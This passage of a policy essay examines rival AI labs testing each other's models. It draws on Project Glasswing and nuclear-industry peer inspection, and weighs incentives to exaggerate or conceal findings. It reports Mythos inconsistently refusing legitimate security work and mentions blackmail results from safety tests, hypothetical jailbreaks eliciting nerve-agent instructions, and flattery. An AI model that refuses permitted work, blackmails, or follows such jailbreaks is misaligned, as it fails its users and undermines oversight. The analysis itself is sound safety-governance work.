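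The companies could agree on a minimum time for each danger. If each tester had to spend two weeks on each of the four dangers and could choose how to use the remaining two weeks, Google would probably spend them on the danger to its own systems. Its chance of finding that danger would fall from 92% to 86%, and its chance of finding the accident from 78% to 63%. But its chance of finding each of the two neglected dangers would rise from 39% to 63%.

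A rival's own exposure to a danger can't be the only thing that guides its search. In the 2025 exchange, Anthropic tested for flattery, which mainly hurt OpenAI's users, but neither company tested whether the other's models could carry out cyberattacks. Both companies mostly reused existing tests, which explains those choices better than exposure does. A rival may also look for harm to a competitor's users because the finding would embarrass the competitor, and many people who do this work care about the harm itself.

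### What companies did with early access to Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic gave some of its competitors access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the public couldn't use. Anthropic was worried about how well the model could find and exploit security flaws, so it offered access only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names the 11 outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations received access.

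Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop their own AI models, which shows that Anthropic was willing to let competitors use an unreleased model under some conditions. But all three sell access to Claude through their cloud services, which gives them a reason to want it to succeed. OpenAI, xAI and Meta were not among the named partners. DigitalToday, a Korean outlet, reported that Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangers in its models, told the journalist Alex Heath he would welcome OpenAI "in principle". Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reported that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model for selected companies.

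The partners mostly searched their own software. Anthropic reported on 22 May, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), that about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Most had each found hundreds in their own products, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which protects websites and carries much of their traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

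Some partners also checked code beyond their own, usually code they relied on. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes running the model on more than 50 of the company's own code repositories and on the open-source projects it depends on. When the model found a flaw in shared code, another stage checked whether an attacker could reach it through Cloudflare's systems. Cloudflare considered this stage the most important. That priority makes sense for a company protecting its network, but a flaw that can't hurt Cloudflare may still hurt others who use the same code.

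Anthropic did the broadest search itself, using the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The scan found 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated as high or critical. Even this search was partly self-interested, since Anthropic said that much of its own infrastructure relies on these projects. A security research firm claimed to have found a way into Apple's macOS with Mythos's help, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities*. Firms like that can build a reputation by finding flaws in other people's products, so they have a reason to search even when their own systems aren't exposed.

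This pattern fits the claim about exposure but is weak evidence for it, because Anthropic had asked the partners to find and fix weaknesses in their own "foundational systems". The partners were also using the model to test software, whereas Musk wants competitors to test the model itself, and nobody had asked Google to check whether Mythos would deceive its users or help make a biological weapon.

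Cloudflare's version of Mythos lacked the extra safeguards that Anthropic puts on public models, but it still sometimes refused legitimate security work. The refusals were inconsistent. In one case, the model refused to examine a project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment, although the code was the same. Cloudflare concluded that these refusals were too unreliable to be the only protection on a public model. A company that uses a model for its own work can thus notice a fault that matters to others, but only if the fault interferes with that work.

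Exposure seems to have mattered more in fixing the flaws. By 22 May, open-source maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Companies using a separate Anthropic product with a weaker model had fixed more than 2,100 flaws in about three weeks. Anthropic said this was largely because those companies were repairing their own code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. The comparison is loose, since the 2,100 included flaws of any severity and the maintainers had not had the reports for long.

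Outsiders can't check most of the partners' results. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's public register covers only open-source software, so flaws that Microsoft or Cisco quietly fix in their own products don't appear there.

In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including companies in power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says Anthropic chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if someone attacked it. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

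The same approach could correct for exposure in rival testing. A hospital group has far more to lose than Google does from a model that attacks hospitals, so it would have good reason to look for that danger. It would need help from people who know how to test a model, and the developer would have to trust one more outsider with an unreleased model. But a hospital group is much less likely than Google to use what it learns to build a competing model.

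### How nuclear operators inspect one another

American nuclear power companies have inspected one another's plants since the early 1980s, and they have unusually good reasons to take the inspections seriously. After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to any new government rules. Two months later, the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

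The best short account of how INPO works is from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO after the 2010 spill as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years.

An inspection team had about 20 members. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest joined for that one inspection and had to come from other operators. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site, and a week or two writing and reviewing its report. Its members watched staff handle simulated emergencies and, where possible, observed the plant starting up or shutting down. INPO discouraged checklists because it didn't want inspectors to tick boxes.

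INPO then gave each plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Every year its president met the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and no plant had received one since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

The public never saw any of this. INPO shared useful lessons with other operators on a private website after removing the plant's name. James Ellis, who led INPO, listed confidentiality among the features that made the system work. A manager who knows that a finding won't reach the newspapers is probably more willing to show inspectors what is wrong.

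Secrecy could also have let bad operators do nothing, but two other organisations put pressure on them. The first was Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the plant owners run jointly. Its staff could look at the grades at INPO's offices, but not take copies, and it charged the best plants lower premiums. A company that left INPO would have had to show that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and would probably have lost its insurance.

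The second was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses plants. INPO met its officials four times a year and told them about serious problems at particular plants. At Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's inspectors began reporting widespread safety problems in December 1984, including employees asleep at work. INPO wasn't satisfied with the owner's response and sent more inspectors and sterner letters. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. A panel of industry experts assembled by INPO condemned the owner's plan to reopen it, and several of the company's top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

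Peach Bottom shows that companies will sometimes be harsh with another company in their industry. But the case took at least three years, and the government held the power to close the plant.

The oil spill commission thought INPO had probably helped make plants safer. Since the 1980s, the industry had greatly reduced automatic emergency shutdowns and cut its collective radiation accident rate to a sixth. But the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants too gently, and questioned whether INPO could be impartial when the industry paid for it. Most of INPO's board were chief executives of the companies it inspected, though Ellis described INPO as independent of its board and members.

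Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that nuclear power companies came together because they saw unsafe operators as a threat to them all. Before Three Mile Island, each company had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards, executives understood that an accident at one badly run plant could turn the public and the government against every plant in the country. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* gives the same explanation for the industry's support of INPO. Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, adds that the companies also had a financial reason, because federal law on accident liability had in effect made the plants one another's insurers.

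In the ten-week example, this is the accident that brings regulation on everyone. It got only three of the ten weeks, but it was the nuclear companies' main concern. Their inspectors therefore had a selfish reason to look for accidents that would kill bystanders.

AI developers have some of this shared exposure. If one company's model helped someone start an epidemic, the public probably wouldn't distinguish much between that company and its competitors. Competitors therefore have good reason to test whether a rival's model would help someone make biological weapons. They have much less reason to look for a chatbot's tendency to encourage delusions or make up facts, because the damage would fall mostly on the chatbot's developer, and some of that developer's customers might switch to a rival.

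AI developers also compete more directly than nuclear operators do. The Oil & Gas Journal noted that oil companies worry more about competition law than regulated utilities do, and also fear exposing proprietary information to one another. The oil spill commission also described this fear of exposure, and suggested that designs are more alike in nuclear power than in offshore drilling. A Google engineer who learns how OpenAI's new model works could do much more to take its customers than a nuclear inspector who learns how another company maintains its pumps.

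Musk's scheme would also lack most of what gave INPO's findings force. No regulator would have clear power to stop a release after a rival's warning, and no insurer would raise the developer's premiums. The oil spill commission warned against relying on companies to police themselves without government oversight. In 2004, the US financial regulator let large investment banks assess much of their own risk under a voluntary programme. After banks such as Bear Stearns failed to judge the danger of a fall in house prices, the regulator's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed".

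Developers could copy some of INPO's methods without waiting for a law. They could lend staff to a shared testing team, exclude employees of the company being tested, and present the results to all the chief executives together. They could also set up a joint insurer, though it would struggle to set fair premiums because AI accidents have so far been few and varied.

Accidents have both prompted peer inspection and improved it. The World Association of Nuclear Operators does similar reviews in other countries. According to the Nuclear Plant Journal (2018), it decided to do them more often after "the events in Japan", presumably the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Its members now get one every four years, with a follow-up after two. A scheme for AI models would have to work much faster because developers release new ones so often.

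### Exaggerating, and going easy on a rival

A rival that finds a danger may have reasons not to report it accurately. Competitors haven't yet tested one another's unreleased models under a scheme like Musk's, so these motives are inferences from what each company could gain.

A rival might exaggerate a danger to delay a competitor's launch. If Google and OpenAI planned to release models in the same month, delaying OpenAI's by two weeks could be worth a lot of money to Google. Google could exaggerate without inventing anything, by describing an answer that any chemistry textbook contains as help with a weapon, or by reporting the one run in which the model misbehaved and leaving out the 99 in which it didn't.

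The best safeguard is to require evidence that someone else can reproduce, including the prompts, the settings and the number of runs. Cloudflare similarly checks the flaws its software agents report by having a second agent, with different instructions, try to disprove each one. The second agent can't report flaws of its own. When one company tests another's model, an independent evaluator that gains nothing from delaying the release could try to disprove the findings.

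Checking takes time, however, and a dishonest rival wants delay. In Project Glasswing, checking was a heavy burden even though nobody was trying to cause trouble. Security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 of the flaws in open-source software that Mythos had rated as high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% were serious enough to be rated high or critical.

The maintainers who received the reports have had mixed results. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, got 45 reports and had analysed 34 of them by early November. Nineteen weren't security flaws, and he confirmed another six as minor. By then, Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings, and its register listed 217 as fixed. Many of the rest hadn't been checked, and Anthropic said its staff couldn't keep up.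 Some maintainers had asked to receive all findings unchecked, so Anthropic wasn't always to blame for the burden.

If seven rivals each sent a developer 45 reports, the developer's staff would have to check 315 in two weeks, or more than 22 a day. Adding rivals also makes a serious false alarm more likely. If each rival had a 5% chance of raising one about any given model, about 30% of launches would face at least one false alarm with seven rivals, compared with 5% with one.

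The companies could keep a record of each rival's warnings and give less weight to warnings from companies that had often been wrong. But a company might issue only two or three serious warnings a year, which is too few to tell dishonesty from bad luck. The record could also discourage honest warnings, because a tester who suspects a danger on the last day of testing, without time to prove it, might say nothing.

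The opposite temptation is to be lenient and hope for the same in return. At the current pace of releases, a company that criticises a competitor's model can expect that competitor to be testing its own model within a couple of months. The two companies could become lenient without any agreement, simply by noticing that mild reports tend to get mild reports back.

Independent evaluators also avoid friction with developers. An employee of METR, commenting on the forum post *Model access for third-parties*, wrote that it "is not very adversarial with labs on an everyday level" and has options it doesn't use. The employee didn't see this as a problem as long as METR controls what it publishes. Rivals would have an extra reason to be polite, because a developer such as OpenAI could criticise their models in return, whereas METR has none.

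To discourage leniency, every rival could send its findings to an independent evaluator before the developer or any other rival sees them. A company that left out or played down a fault would then risk looking careless if another rival reported it in full. In the 2025 exchange, by contrast, each company saw the other's results before publication and had a chance to ask for gentler wording.

Having many rivals test a model makes it likely that at least one will report a fault that many of them find. If seven rivals all found a fault and each kept quiet half the time, independently of the others, only 1 such fault in 128 would stay hidden. But half of the faults found by only one rival would stay hidden, and these are the faults for which having many testers matters most, since nobody else would have caught them. The 1 in 128 figure also wouldn't hold if the companies had all learned to go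 easy on one another, because their decisions to keep quiet wouldn't be independent.

### Keeping quiet about a shared fault, and studying the product

A company has a particular reason not to report a fault in a rival's model if its own model has the same fault. Suppose xAI finds a prompt that gets both OpenAI's new model and its own model, Grok, to explain how to make a nerve agent. If xAI reports this, OpenAI's staff will probably try the prompt on Grok right away. Reporters and regulators may then ask xAI why it kept Grok on sale.

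Companies sometimes disclose such faults themselves. Anthropic published its blackmail results even though Opus 4 did worse than GPT-4.1. But Anthropic chose when to publish, and no competitor was waiting for the result. Partners in Project Glasswing asked for confidentiality at the start, according to the Anthropic statement in ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. Anthropic later loosened the terms so that partners could share what they found with other companies, governments and the press.

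One safeguard is to require every tester to run the same tests on its own latest model and submit both sets of results. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025, mainly for comparison. A company could still leave out a test that it expects its own model to fail, and it would be hard for an outsider to prove that it did so deliberately. An independent evaluator could therefore choose some of the tests.

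The companies could also give one another time to fix shared faults. Software firms usually wait 90 days after discovering a flaw before they publish it, or about 45 days after a fix becomes available. Under a similar rule, xAI would tell OpenAI about the nerve agent prompt immediately, and neither company would publish it until both had dealt with it. xAI would then lose less by reporting honestly. But 90 days is far longer than the two weeks before a launch, so customers might use both models for months without knowing about the fault.

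INPO's practice of removing names would help less here than in nuclear power. Musk's list has only eight or nine companies, and anyone with the prompt could try it on all their public models in an afternoon. The company that sent the report might stay anonymous, but everyone would soon know which models had the fault.

A rival could also use a safety test to study the product, even without distillation. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic guarded against this by letting participants use Mythos only for security work, not for product development or research. Graham acknowledged that this was unequal, since Anthropic could use the model however it liked, but called such an arrangement standard practice.

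That line is as hard to draw as it was in Anthropic's dispute with OpenAI in 2025. Cloudflare's staff used Mythos to improve the software that runs their searches for flaws, and compared Mythos with other frontier models. They found that the other models often spotted the same bugs but failed to combine them into a working attack. This was legitimate security work, and Cloudflare doesn't sell a rival to Claude. But if Google did the same, it would gain better software for its own models and a clear idea of where Gemini needed to improve.

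A clean team would help only if Google's competitors trusted Google to keep the testers apart from the people who build Gemini. Developers don't always trust one another that much. Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology, reports that OpenAI cut off the programming tool Cursor on 12 November after SpaceX bought it, and that OpenAI cited earlier breaches of contract. SpaceX also owns xAI, so OpenAI would probably be wary of letting xAI test its next model.

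A stricter safeguard would keep the model away from rivals. Each rival would send its tests to an independent evaluator, who would run them and pass on only the results that showed a danger. Google would learn if OpenAI's model had helped with a nerve agent, but not how well it writes programs. But Google's testers couldn't follow up on a strange answer, so they would be less likely to find a danger that nobody had written a test for.
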